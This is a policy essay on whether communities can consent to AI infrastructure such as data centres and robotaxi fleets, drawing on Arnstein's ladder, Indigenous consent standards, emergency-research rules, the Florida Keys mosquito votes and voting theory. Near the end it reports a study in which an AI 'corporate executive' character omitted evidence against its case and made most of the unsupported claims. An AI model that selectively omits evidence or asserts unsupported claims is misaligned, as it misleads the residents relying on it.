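The best-known scale for ranking how much power residents have is Arnstein's 1969 *Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which drew on her work as an adviser to Model Cities, a US federal programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods. The bottom two of its eight rungs are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use committees to win support or to correct residents' supposed failings. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein calls tokenism because residents may listen, speak and even advise while officials keep the right to decide. The top three, partnership,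 delegated power and citizen control, give residents a growing share of the decision.

Consultation is the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, and Arnstein thought that on its own it was "a window-dressing ritual". At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked 300 mostly hostile residents to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic, then offered the show of hands as proof that residents had taken part in planning. Consultation sometimes worked better. In Denver, local shopkeepers overcharged poor residents, and planners assumed the residents needed lessons in how to shop. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead, though nothing had obliged them to listen.

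The ladder places a residents' veto under delegated power, so consent in the strict sense belongs near the top. The ladder ranks people's power over a project, so it has no rung for acceptance, acquiescence or social licence, which describe how people feel about it.

Arnstein's account of Philadelphia is the most useful for communities that cannot block a project. Federal law gave the city council the final say over every Model Cities plan, but residents still gained substantial power over the plan. The city wrote an application of more than 400 pages, then asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened a protest, won time to review the document and rewrote the section on participation. Their organisation gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month to pay its own organisers and planners. The city could not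 send any plan to the council until it had settled its differences with the organisation.

That outcome was unusual. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so only after residents angrily demanded it. Those residents had leverage because they could threaten to oppose the city's federal grant. A town whose authority over a data centre has been preempted often has no similar leverage unless a law provides it.

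Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither residents nor officials form a single bloc. The ladder also measures only power. A town council could have complete control over a data centre application and still approve it without knowing how much water the building would use.

### From patients to communities

*Unpacking the idea of democratic community consent-based siting for energy infrastructure* (Webler and Tuler, 2020) traces consent through medical ethics, research ethics, international development and political theory. In medicine and research, the person who agrees to a treatment or an experiment is normally the one who undergoes it. Development projects such as dams and mines raised the same concerns about understanding, pressure and the power to refuse for whole groups.

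A patient who refuses an operation decides for one body, but when 60% of a county's voters agree to host a data centre, the other 40% have to live beside it too. In *Community Consent is Key to Waste Disposal*, an interview published by the nuclear-waste company Deep Isolation, Webler says that a collective decision does not require everybody to agree. Community consent is therefore a way for a group to decide, and the group needs some justification for binding the members who voted no.

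A resident who votes against a data centre and loses has consented to it no more than a resident of a town that the state has overruled. This weakens the common argument that preemption is wrong because some residents did not agree. Anyone who thinks the local vote is legitimate and the state's decision is not needs a further reason why the town is the right group to decide, for example that its members share the burden or know the place.

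### Free, prior and informed consent

The most developed standard of group consent belongs to Indigenous peoples. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, refers in several articles to their free, prior and informed consent. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) explains each word:

- "Free" rules out intimidation and manipulation. It also means that a people chooses its own representatives and helps to design the consultation.
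- "Prior" means that a people takes part while the project is still being designed, with enough time to reach a decision in its own way.
- "Informed" covers the project's size, pace, reversibility and possible harm, in a language people understand, along with the resources their institutions need to assess it.

The right belongs to the people as a group, so no individual member can exercise it alone.

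Whether consent includes a veto is disputed, and the Expert Mechanism's text gives some support to both sides. It describes the state's duty as dialogue and negotiation "with consent as the objective", which might allow a state to go ahead if it negotiates in good faith and fails to get a yes. But the same text bases the standard on a people's right to say yes or no, and includes a right to influence the outcome, not only to be heard. In 2026 a UN working group on business and human rights issued guidance on the subject. *ONU publica diretrizes sobre consentimento livre, prévio e informado de povos indígenas* (Levi, 2026) reports that this guidance, too, distinguishes consent from prior consultation.

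Canadian courts are working out what the Declaration requires. In 2024 the country's nuclear regulator approved a nuclear-waste landfill at Chalk River, Ontario, on land that the Kebaowek First Nation regards as its traditional territory. The First Nation argued that the regulator should have considered the Declaration when judging whether consultation was adequate, and a federal court ordered more consultation. On October 16, 2026, the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision. *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law* (Mach, 2026) reports that the court found that Canada's 2021 statute on the Declaration sets up a process for resolving conflicts with Canadian law but does not put the Declaration's articles into immediate effect. The First Nation has since turned to the Supreme Court, according to a headline in a digest by First Peoples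 Law (2026).

A duty to consult can still have force when a court enforces it. British Columbia had declared a large gold mine "substantially started", which spared it a new environmental assessment. *B.C. court finds province didn't properly consult First Nation* (Chiang, 2026) reports that a judge sent the declaration back to the ministry because the province had not properly consulted the Tsetsaut Skii km Lax Ha Nation. The nation now has 90 days to make its case, but it has no veto, and the ministry may reach the same conclusion again.

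Free, prior and informed consent rests on self-determination and a history of dispossession, so a Texas county cannot claim it merely because a data centre is coming. An Indigenous people whose land a data centre would occupy has a much stronger claim. For other communities, the standard is mainly useful as a description of a serious process.

### Research on patients who cannot be asked

Emergency medicine offers a precedent for situations where nobody can get consent from everyone at risk. Doctors need clinical trials to learn which treatments work, but a patient whose heart has stopped cannot consent to one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created what it called "a narrow exception" to informed consent in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996).

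The current text is in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, section 50.24 of Title 21 of the federal regulations. An institutional review board, the committee that judges the ethics of a study, may approve a trial only if an independent physician agrees and the board documents all of the following:

1. The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and a trial is necessary to find out what works.
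2. Consent is not feasible, because the patients are incapacitated, treatment must begin before anyone can get consent from their legal representatives, and researchers cannot reasonably identify future patients in advance.
3. The patients themselves may benefit directly, earlier studies support that hope, and the risks are reasonable given their condition.
4. Researchers could not practicably carry out the trial without the exception.
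5. Researchers have defined the period in which treatment could work, and will use it to try to reach a representative and, if feasible, ask for consent.
6. The board has approved a consent form and procedure for the cases in which somebody can be asked.
7. The patients receive additional protections.

As additional protections, researchers or the board must consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which the patients will come. They must publicly disclose the plan, its risks and its expected benefits before the trial starts, and publish the results afterwards. An independent committee must monitor the data. If researchers cannot reach a legal representative, they must try, where feasible, to give another family member the chance to object.

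Researchers must also tell patients or their families about the trial as soon as possible, and they can end the patient's participation without penalty. If a board rejects a trial on ethical grounds, the sponsor has to tell the FDA and any other board asked to review a similar trial, so it cannot quietly look for a more lenient board.

The board must consult the community but makes the decision itself, and the regulation never describes the community's response as consent. The regulation is therefore a model of safeguards for cases where consent is unavailable. The safeguards also burden researchers. *Research Without Consent* (2003), an article in an emergency-medicine journal, found that the rules had ended a moratorium of almost four years on most resuscitation research, but that researchers had used the exception infrequently and saw many obstacles to using it.

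People who share the road with robotaxis are like these patients in that nobody can know in advance which of them a car will hit. The comparison is weaker in other ways.

| | Emergency trial | Robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Why nobody can ask each person | Patients are incapacitated, time is short, and nobody knows who they will be | Nobody knows who will be hurt, but residents can speak and vote |
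| Urgency | Patients may die without a better treatment | Human drivers kill people, but a city has time to deliberate |
| Benefit to those at risk | The board must find a prospect of direct benefit | Waymo's record suggests fewer injuries; other operators do not publish their driverless mileage |
| Way out | Patients or families can end participation | Pedestrians would have to avoid the streets |
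| End date | The trial finishes and researchers publish the results | The service can continue and change indefinitely |

The first row matters most because the medical exception applies only where nobody is available to give consent in time. Individual consent to robotaxis is impossible, but a city could hold a vote or let its council decide. When a state prevents this, its own law is the obstacle to consent. The state may have good reasons for that law, such as the need for a common vehicle standard, but it cannot justify the law by claiming that nobody was available to consent.

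Emergency medical trials may enroll patients without their consent because treatment cannot wait, but the doctors running them must still consult the community, disclose their plans and accept independent monitoring. It is hard to see why a commercial service under no such time pressure should do less. There is a fair reason for lighter procedures, since a trial does something to a patient's body, while a robotaxi adds a small risk to streets that are already dangerous, and nobody consults a city before a new model of delivery van arrives. That reason is less convincing as a case for no procedures at all, given that Nashville's transport director learned from a newspaper that driverless cars were coming.

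### The argument from unconsented risk

Some opponents of a deployment think that even good safeguards would miss the point. Their argument, applied to robotaxis, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The fleet exposes everybody who uses the streets to some risk of injury.
2. Most of those people have not agreed to that risk.
3. It is illegitimate to impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it.
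4. Therefore it is illegitimate to operate the fleet.

The first premise is true even if robotaxis are much safer than human drivers. Fewer people would be hurt overall, but some of the people injured by robotaxis would not have been hurt without them. The second premise is also hard to deny, because passengers accept a company's terms but cyclists and pedestrians do not. Going out into the street doesn't count as agreeing, since staying indoors is not a realistic way to refuse.

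The third premise is too strong, because ordinary life imposes risks on everyone. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and a household with a wood stove pollutes its neighbours' air. If each exposed person had to agree, a single objector could stop all traffic. A defender can answer that people tolerate these risks because they are roughly mutual, since most people endangered by other drivers also drive or at least benefit from driving. That answer has some force against a robotaxi company and more against a data centre. Residents of Archbald, Pennsylvania, who would live near 588 backup diesel generators, impose no comparable risk on the developer. The comparison with ordinary life therefore justifies many small, shared risks, but a heavy, one-sided risk needs some other justification.

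Another reply is that elected legislatures authorise risks for everyone, as when they set speed limits. Democracies normally settle such questions this way, and a state legislature has as good a claim to democratic authority as a town council. But representation can fail a particular group. Arnstein quotes the writer Adam Walinsky on Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people that got its first member of Congress in 1968, and only after a lawsuit. Walinsky asked in what sense the system could have "spoken for" the district during its years of neglect. Tuler and Webler also doubt that winning a general election gives officials a mandate for a single decision with severe and lasting local effects. The legislature may also pass only a general law and leave appointed regulators to approve a particular robotaxi fleet, as happened in San Francisco in 2023.

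The most persuasive reply is that a fair procedure can make a decision legitimate without unanimous consent. People accept verdicts and election results they dislike if the rules were known beforehand and their side had a proper chance. Tuler and Webler similarly ask that everyone involved in a siting decision understand how the choice will be made, and that the parties negotiate the rules before the process begins. This reply defends an approval only if the procedure was fair.

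The third premise should therefore be that imposing a substantial risk on people without their agreement is illegitimate *unless* a fair procedure authorised it and they had a real chance to influence the result. The argument is then an objection to approvals in which the people at risk had no such chance, not to robotaxis or data centres in general.

### A standard for decisions a community cannot block

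"Consent" is the wrong word when a community's refusal cannot change the decision. A regulator that uses it claims that residents agreed to something they could not refuse, and they may reasonably feel misled when they discover this.

The US Department of Energy used to call its approach to siting nuclear waste "consent-based" and said that it sought communities' "willing and informed consent". The programme became "collaboration-based" in early 2025, according to *Collaboration-Based Siting for Management of Spent Nuclear Fuel in the United States* (Krahn, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the Keystone Policy Center, a nonprofit that mediates public disputes, now uses the new term too. Keystone's *Consent-Based Siting* described an approach that lets a community veto a project or negotiate an agreement. Its *Collaboration-Based Siting* describes joint fact-finding and decision-making,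 and does not mention a veto.

The new term is more accurate if communities can no longer refuse. That is unclear, because Krahn and colleagues' definition still refers to communities that volunteer. If communities can still refuse, the new term hides their power to do so, which is the most important thing about the programme.

A decision that the affected community cannot block can still meet a weaker standard of legitimacy. It has five requirements:

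- *Early notice.* Affected people get clear information while the important details can still change.
- *Assured influence.* They have a right to put their case, and the means to prepare it, before a body that can alter or reject the project.
- *A reasoned answer.* The body responds to their main objections, and a court or other independent reviewer can send the decision back if it does not.
- *Fair terms.* Those who bear the heaviest burdens receive protection or compensation in proportion.
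- *Continuing review.* Somebody independent of the developer monitors the results and publishes them, and the regulator can tighten or withdraw its approval.

The requirements of early notice and assured influence come from the standards for Indigenous peoples, and the Philadelphia case shows that a community can have influence without the final say. The British Columbia mine case shows the value of a reviewer who can demand a better answer. Fair terms address one-sided risk, and continuing review is adapted from the monitoring and disclosure required in emergency research. Mechanisms can meet each requirement to different degrees, so one can do better than another without being perfect.

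The standard gives residents less than consent would, because a regulator could satisfy all five requirements and still approve a data centre that nearly everyone in the county opposes. Objections might lead to a quieter data centre or one that uses less water, but residents who do not want it there on any terms would get only an explanation.

Even so, some existing arrangements fail the standard. West Virginia's data centre law falls short on assured influence, because a comment period on general certification rules gives people little say over a particular building. It also falls short on fair terms, because the neighbours lose both local protection and much of the money that might have compensated them.

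## Who the affected community is and how its view is established

The weaker standard entitles the people a deployment affects to notice and influence, but somebody has to decide who those people are. For a data centre near a county line, they might be the county's voters, everyone close enough to hear it, or everyone who shares its river or electricity grid. These groups can give different answers to the same proposal.

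A vote cannot settle who should vote, because the result depends on who takes part. If people across the county line ask for a say, the county's own residents may vote to refuse them, but the request may pass if both groups vote. Each further vote to choose the voters raises the same question. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem.

*Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) divides the problem into three parts. Domain is where and to whom a decision applies, constituency is who takes part in making it, and scope is the range of issues a body may decide. Oxford City Council's scope, for example, includes rubbish collection in Oxford but not health services. Ideally, the people who live in an area decide for that area, and only on issues that are properly theirs.

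Preemption reduces what a council can decide but doesn't change who votes for it or what territory it covers. A data centre that draws on a shared aquifer creates a different mismatch, because its effects reach beyond the council's territory. Possible remedies include extending the vote to more people, moving the decision to a regional body, and limiting how much water the data centre may take.

### Residents, the affected and the governed

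The affected community is usually defined as the people who legally live in the municipality. Goodin rejects this definition in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, but first gives the best defence of it he can. People who live near each other tend to affect each other often, deeply, predictably and in many ways, so they gain from deciding some things jointly, and standing rules save them from bargaining afresh over every dispute. Goodin objects that nearness was only ever a proxy for these effects, and he thinks it has become a poor one now that states and companies affect people far away. Distance is still a good guide to who suffers from a data centre's noise, but it is almost useless for identifying whose electricity bills the data centre affects.

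A second answer is that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, criticises this principle after carefully stating it as the view that competent adults should have an equal right to take part in a decision if, and only if, it is likely to affect their interests significantly. The principle explains why a town should not be free to put a polluting plant on its border and ignore the people on the other side.

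Who is affected depends on what the voters choose. If one county refuses a data centre, the developer may build it in the next, whose residents had no vote on the refusal. If only actual effects count, nobody can know who should make the decision until it has been made. Counting possible effects includes almost everybody. In a 2007 article that Lagerspetz quotes, Goodin accepted this and concluded that, ideally, almost everybody on earth would have a vote on almost every decision. Goodin admitted that this was impractical and proposed looking for the best approximation. Lagerspetz replies that people adopted the principle of including everyone affected because they wanted help in drawing boundaries, and that it doesn't provide any on this reading.

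The principle can also fail by including too many people. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people but lets a million others vote too. Goodin thought the extra million would do no harm, since people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz answers that real voters act on prejudices, mistakes and trivial interests. Even random votes might not cancel out. If a million people each toss a coin, the gap between the yes and no totals has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, so they would overturn a unanimous block of 1,000 about 16% of the time. If just 50.1% of them voted against the affected people, their 2,000-vote lead would be enough to defeat the block.

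It is also unclear why people with unequal stakes should have equal votes. Nineteenth-century local elections in Sweden and Finland gave each voter between one and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid, and Lagerspetz notes that defenders of such systems argued that public decisions affected the rich more. Goodin has a good defence of one person, one vote. A council decides many things, and a resident with little at stake in one decision will have more at stake in another, so the differences roughly balance over time. But Goodin concedes that this doesn't work for a body that deals with a single subject, such as a water board. The defence is weakest for a referendum on one data centre, which is narrower still.

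The third answer is that everyone who must obey a decision should have a say in it. Miller finds this more convincing because laws shape people's lives by opening some options and closing others, and a vote gives some protection against domination. But the principle leaves out people who are affected by a decision without having to obey it. When a residents' association plants trees and repaints buildings, it orders nobody to do anything, yet the residents should surely have a say. So should a data centre's neighbours, who have to listen to the generators although the permit gives them no orders. The principle also assumes that people already know which body has the power to decide, and that is what a preemption dispute is about. Everyone in West Virginia must obey the state's data centre law, so the principle supports the legislature at least as well as it supports a county.

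The three answers treat the groups around a data centre and a robotaxi fleet differently:

| Group | Legal residents of the host municipality | Everyone significantly affected | Everyone who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre: neighbours | Included only if they live inside the boundary | Included | Doubtful, since the permit binds the developer |
| Data centre: electricity customers | Mostly excluded | Included if bills rise noticeably, perhaps in several states | Included when a regulator sets their rates, but not when a county approves the site |
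| Data centre: downstream water users | Mostly excluded | Included if the river's flow or quality changes | Included only if the same authority controls their water |
| Robotaxis: pedestrians | Residents included, commuters and visitors excluded | Included, though each person's risk is small | Included, since traffic law binds everyone on the street |
| Robotaxis: people who drive for a living | Excluded if they commute from elsewhere | Included if they lose income | Included as road users, but not because of their jobs |
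| Robotaxis: disabled riders | Residents included | Included, whether they gain or lose transport | Doubtful, since access rules bind the companies |

None of the columns defines a satisfactory electorate. The first leaves out people who bear heavy burdens, the second has no clear boundary, and the third misses much of what people object to.

A better solution starts from the fact that people can have an interest in a decision without having a right to make it. Miller points out that job applicants have a great deal at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can, however, demand that the committee properly consider their interests. Lagerspetz likewise keeps a weaker form of the all-affected principle, in which people who are significantly affected normally have a right to be heard. Depending on the setting, that may mean a right to information,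 consultation, an appeal or even reconsideration.

For an AI deployment, this suggests that everyone affected should have a right to be heard, wherever they live, while any binding vote should belong to a body whose membership is settled in advance. Rideshare drivers from the suburbs could then put their case to a city without voting in its elections. Disabled riders would also benefit, although most already have a vote. They are a small minority, and Miller warns that adding a minority to an electorate may not change the outcome and may even harden the majority against that minority. A wheelchair user would probably gain more from a regulator's duty to answer a specific objection than from one vote among hundreds of thousands.

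### A majority that votes for a net loss

Suppose a town of 10,000 voters is deciding whether to accept a data centre. It would save 9,700 of them $50 each in local taxes. The other 300 live beside the site and would each lose $5,000 in home value. If everyone votes according to their own finances, the data centre wins with 97% of the vote. But the winners gain $485,000 in total and the neighbours lose $1.5 million, so the town as a whole is $1,015,000 worse off.

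The winners could not compensate the neighbours in full, because their combined gain would cover less than a third of the neighbours' loss. The data centre would have to save each winner about $155 before they could do so. In practice, payments to a town can fail to reach the data centre's nearest neighbours at all.

Letting only the neighbours vote produces the opposite mistake. If the data centre saved the other 9,700 voters $200 each, they would gain $1.94 million, which is $440,000 more than the neighbours would lose. The winners could afford to compensate everyone who lost, but the 300 neighbours would still vote no if they expected no compensation.

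Weighting votes by the money at stake would give the right answer in both cases. In the first, the neighbours would hold about 76% of the voting power and the town would refuse. But somebody would have to measure the stakes, and Goodin observes that people asked to state their own would be tempted to exaggerate. Money also isn't a neutral measure, because a loss of $5,000 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one, and the value of a house is a poor guide to how constant noise affects a tenant.

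The example shows that a vote counts the people on each side but ignores how much each of them stands to gain or lose. This does not rule out voting, but a fair procedure has to examine the heaviest individual losses separately, even when the majority is overwhelming.

### The Florida Keys votes of 2016

In a rare case from outside AI, a Florida county and the neighbourhood inside it that would host a project voted on the project on the same day. Oxitec, a British biotechnology company, wanted to release three million modified male mosquitoes in Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people near Key West. Most of their offspring would die, which would reduce the species that spreads Zika and dengue. According to Roen's *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*, Key Haven voted against the trial by 419 to 224 (65% to 35%). Monroe County, which includes Key Haven, voted for it by 23,218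 to 16,912 (58% to 42%).

Neither vote was binding, and the board of the local mosquito control district kept the final decision. According to KFF Health News' *Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes Split A Straw-Poll Vote In The Florida Keys* (2016), the company considered Key Haven an ideal site because seawater and a highway isolate the mosquitoes there. Residents' wishes were not the reason for choosing it.

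The two electorates were in effect answering different questions. Most voters in the county were voting on whether to test the mosquitoes somewhere in the Keys, which might protect them from disease at no risk to their own street, while voters in Key Haven were voting on whether to hold the test in their own neighborhood. Key Haven cast only 643 of about 40,000 votes, so a majority of the county's voters would have voted yes even if all of Key Haven's had voted no.

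Phil Goodman, the board's chairman, welcomed the county's result. KFF Health News reported that he thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety, but expected the board to look for another site. The board approved a contract with Oxitec 3–2, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*. But the split result stalled the decision about the trial itself, and that version of the mosquito was never released in the Keys.

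Oxitec returned with a second version. The federal Environmental Protection Agency approved a field test in May 2020, Florida's agriculture department followed in June, and the board of the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District voted 4–1 in August to go ahead, according to the district's *Oxitec Mosquito Trial*. *Genetically modified mosquitoes have been OK’d for a first U.S. test flight* (Milius, 2020) reported that the vote followed about two hours of contentious testimony. For the first releases in 2021, the district and Oxitec announced six locations on Cudjoe, Ramrod and Vaca Keys, none in Key Haven. The releases ended in the summer of 2024, which left the federal agency to decide whether mosquito-control programmes could use the product.

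*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* sets out both sides of the disagreement over whether this process was fair. The case for fairness is that nobody forced the trial on Key Haven and that Oxitec went where opposition was weaker. Critics answer that three federal agencies took turns claiming authority, so residents did not know whom to petition. Two of the agencies received more than 3,000 comments in total, and it is unclear what they did with the comments. The critics also suspect that lobbying by Oxitec and environmental groups distorted the votes.

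Goodman told Gov1 that only two precincts in the county voted against the trial in 2016, so voters on the other islands presumably supported it. But that vote was about a trial in Key Haven with a different mosquito. It was not consent to a release beside their own homes in 2021, and a board made the later decision. The Florida Keys Mosquito Control District and Oxitec described public support in the project areas as high, but they were the project's sponsors.

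Some residents of Key Haven put up signs that read "No Consent", and at a later board meeting people argued that a release without each resident's informed consent would violate human rights. In *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes* (2017), Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues reject that argument. Researchers may need consent from people whose blood they take, who answer their questionnaires, or whose homes they use and record as release sites. Living nearby does not by itself make someone a research subject. Somebody must still make the collective decision, and Kolopack and colleagues agree that fair authorisation is critically important.

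A sensible way to divide the decision would be for the county to decide whether to run a trial and for each neighbourhood to decide whether to host it. Something close to this happened for Key Haven, though more through delay than by design. The same division could work for robotaxis, because a company can exclude a district from its service area. It is harder to apply to a data centre that needs one particular power connection, and it fails altogether if every neighbourhood supports the project but refuses to host it.

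### Box Elder County

The dispute in Box Elder County, Utah, was between residents and their elected officials, rather than among voters as in Florida. In the spring of 2026 the county commission voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data centre, more than twice the size of Manhattan, despite local protests. Officials cited its benefits to the economy and national security, The Regulatory Review reported.

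If the community means the county's legal residents, the commissioners have a strong claim to speak for it. The protests do not refute that claim, because a crowd at a meeting may represent a vocal minority or a large majority. A unanimous commission is also weak evidence of local opinion, since a handful of officials can easily agree on something that divides the county, particularly if voters chose them for their views on roads and taxes.

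The appeal to national security makes the case harder to defend as a local decision, because commissioners answer to the county's voters, who have no special authority over national defence. If officials count the project's benefits to people outside the county, they should also count its burdens on people outside it, including anyone who shares the county's water or power grid. Counting only the local burdens against those wider benefits would let almost any project pass.

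The residents who objected ended up in much the same position as people whose county has no power to refuse, even though no state had preempted the commission.

### Council votes, referendums, panels and surveys

One advantage of a council vote is that councillors can change a proposal as well as accept or reject it. They can ask for less water use or delay approval. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, list several recent pauses in North Carolina. Raleigh's council voted 7–1 on October 6, 2026 to stop approving certain large data centres for six months, while residents asked how the city would protect working-class neighbourhoods. The pauses last nine months in Durham County and a year in Orange County, while Charlotte has prolonged one that was already in force and may now run until October 2027. Councillors also decide on many subjects, so Goodin's defence of equal votes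 applies to their elections. The weakness is that very few people decide. In San Marcos, the ban would have failed if one councillor had changed their mind.

A referendum shows clearly what voters want, at least on the question on the ballot. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and the news site Political Wire reported that they sided against data centres in nearly every one. Those majorities make it difficult to dismiss the opposition as a few people with free time. The results also differ from the example of the 300 neighbours, because most voters took the side that people living next to a site would probably favour.

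A referendum records only a yes or a no. A voter who would accept a quieter data centre with its own water supply cannot say so on the ballot, and someone else chooses the wording and the date. People outside the municipality cannot vote, however close they live to the site. A referendum is therefore good evidence of whether a municipality consents, but it reveals little about what residents would want if the project went ahead anyway. Where a state has already removed the local power to refuse, knowing what residents would want is often more useful than knowing whether they consent.

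A citizens' panel is designed to supply an informed community view. Organisers choose perhaps a few dozen people by lot, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, income and other respects. The members hear and question witnesses from several sides, discuss the evidence over several days and write recommendations. They can learn enough to meet the information condition for consent, which few voters have time to do. Organisers can also draw members from across municipal boundaries. A panel on a data centre could include people from downstream towns and reserve seats for residents of the nearest streets, and a panel on robotaxis could reserve seats for wheelchair users.

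But the organisers must still choose which population to draw the panel from, so the boundary problem remains in a milder form. They also choose the witnesses, and a developer or state agency that pays for the panel may choose them badly. Most importantly, the other residents did not select the members and cannot vote them out. A regulator can learn from a panel's recommendations what informed people would ask for, but those recommendations do not amount to the community's consent unless residents have accepted the panel as entitled to speak for them. The same is true of a small committee that negotiates on a town's behalf.

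Surveys are cheaper and reach people who never attend a meeting. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, cite a 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, which asked Americans about three effects of data centres:

| Effect | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% |
| Quality of life for people nearby | 30% | 6% |

Critics outnumber supporters on every question, but more than half of the respondents gave neither answer. Many of them had probably not formed a view. Survey results also depend on the questions asked and who sponsors the survey. In a 2025 survey by Airedale by Modine, which makes cooling equipment for data centres, 45% of respondents expected a data centre to have a positive impact on their community and 19% expected a negative one.

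The Florida Keys are a small example of how the wording used to describe a project can affect a survey about it. *Awareness and Support of Release of Genetically Modified "Sterile" Mosquitoes* describes a 2012 study that selected 400 homes at random, after 80 media and outreach activities in which the insects were called "sterile" because their offspring die before adulthood. By 2016, opponents were telling voters that they would be guinea pigs. Both descriptions were defensible, but someone hearing of the idea for the first time would probably have responded differently to each.

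Petitions are weaker evidence than any of these methods. One against the mosquito trial gathered more than 168,000 signatures, according to Roen, although only about 75,000 people live in the Florida Keys. Many people clearly objected, but the total is almost no evidence of what the people who would live with the mosquitoes thought.

### Simulated residents and Reddit posts

Some researchers now use AI to estimate local opinion without asking local people. In *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, Wu, Han and Ren (2025) created imaginary residents from census data, statistically combining characteristics such as age, income and education so that the totals matched those of a real county. A language model then played each resident, answering 13 questions based on a description of the county and of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre. Each test used 1,000 simulated residents, and a full set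 of tests cost about $36.

When OpenAI's GPT-5 played the residents, 43.6% of the simulated residents supported the data centre in Taylor County, Texas, compared with 9.7% in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The simulated residents' main worries in both counties were water and utility bills, which also came up in a national poll of real people by the news site Heatmap.

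The simulated percentages are much less reliable than the list of worries. They depend heavily on the choice of model. In Taylor County, 20% of the residents simulated by GPT-5 expected positive economic effects, compared with 91% of those simulated by Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Among GPT-5's residents, 40% distrusted the government's ability to regulate, compared with almost none of Qwen's. Only about 2% of GPT-5's residents opposed the data centre, whereas 42% of respondents opposed one in Heatmap's poll. These two figures are not directly comparable, since Heatmap polled the whole country and offered no neutral option, but the gap is large enough to cause concern. Wu and colleagues describe a way to correct the results against a small survey of real residents, which they could not afford to carry out. Newer models may imitate people better, but measuring the improvement would require that comparison.

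Koyama and colleagues instead studied what real people had written, collecting 798 Reddit posts about data centres and the 102,328 comments on them. A language model classified 31% of the posts as against data centres, 12% as in favour and the rest as neither. Posts against them drew about 8.5 times as many comments as posts in favour. The researchers grouped the reasons for opposition, and the two largest groups were water and electricity (43%) and secrecy and disputed approvals (34%).

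The classification rules probably exaggerate the opposition. Posts that expressed concern about water or electricity counted as against, as did posts that reported the rejection of a data centre, even if the poster regretted the decision. The model was less accurate on favourable posts, and the researchers kept only 12 of these 96 posts when they looked for reasons to support data centres. They also warn that Reddit's users are not representative of affected communities. The study is most useful as a list of complaints that officials should be ready to answer. The prominence of secrecy is useful to know about because a county can publish its agreements even if it cannot refuse a project.

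The main objection to simulated polling is that it replaces the people concerned. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic opinions may not substitute for those of real residents, and offer their method as an early screening tool that could encourage better-informed public discussion. Used that way, it might help a developer notice a water problem before choosing a site. But they also suggest that it could help choose the site, and a developer could use it to find the places least likely to resist. They think Taylor County's lower incomes may help explain why its simulated residents were more favourable. A company that followed such results might steer data centres towards poorer counties without speaking to anyone there.

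More accurate predictions would not fully answer the objection. Even if a model could predict every resident's vote, the residents would not have voted, just as a correct guess that a patient would agree to an operation is not the patient's agreement. Residents who take part can also learn something new, change their minds, bargain over conditions or hold an official to a promise, all of which a forecast leaves out.

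AI can support participation without replacing it. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues built a system that lets residents explore maps and documents about data centres, check the sources and see which facts are missing. Two AI characters, an environmental advocate and a corporate executive, argue about the same evidence. Fifteen people used the system to prepare for an imaginary town hall meeting. Some found the argument good practice, while one called the characters stock figures. In separate tests, the executive left out evidence that weakened its case. It also made 14 of the 20 unsupported claims found in the characters' answers, including one that data centres use recycled water for cooling.

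Pačes-Wiles and colleagues say that such characters cannot replace direct participation by affected communities. One of their fifteen participants noticed that the public comments in the system probably came only from English speakers, and recommended delaying the decision until other residents had been heard. The system does not pass residents' views to the officials who decide, so residents who prepare with it still need a hearing or a vote where their answer counts.

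## Local vetoes and the right to withdraw

Residents' answers count most when a refusal can stop the project. A local veto gives the host community the legal power to stop it. An absolute veto can be set aside only by changing the law, while an overridable one allows a higher body to approve the project anyway, usually through a special procedure. A right of withdrawal allows a community to leave a siting process up to a stated point, so that it can study the project before committing itself.

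Most experience with local vetoes and withdrawal rights comes from the search for places to bury nuclear waste. Britain has recently applied something similar to robotaxis.

### How each power changes the bargaining

Suppose a project is worth $100 million to its developer and would do $30 million of harm to the host town. If the town has no veto, the developer can build without offering anything. If the town has an absolute veto, it will refuse any offer worth less than $30 million, and the developer will pay up to $100 million rather than lose the project.

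Now suppose a state board can override the town. The developer thinks it has a 60% chance of winning an override, and the fight would cost it $10 million. It therefore expects to gain $50 million from fighting (60% of $100 million, minus $10 million), so it will pay the town at most $50 million to avoid the fight. The town expects to lose $18 million if it refuses (60% of $30 million), so it does better by accepting any payment above $12 million. The possible deals now range from $12 million to $50 million, so the town could sensibly accept a payment that covers less than half of the harm. Its agreement would show only that it expected to do worse by refusing.

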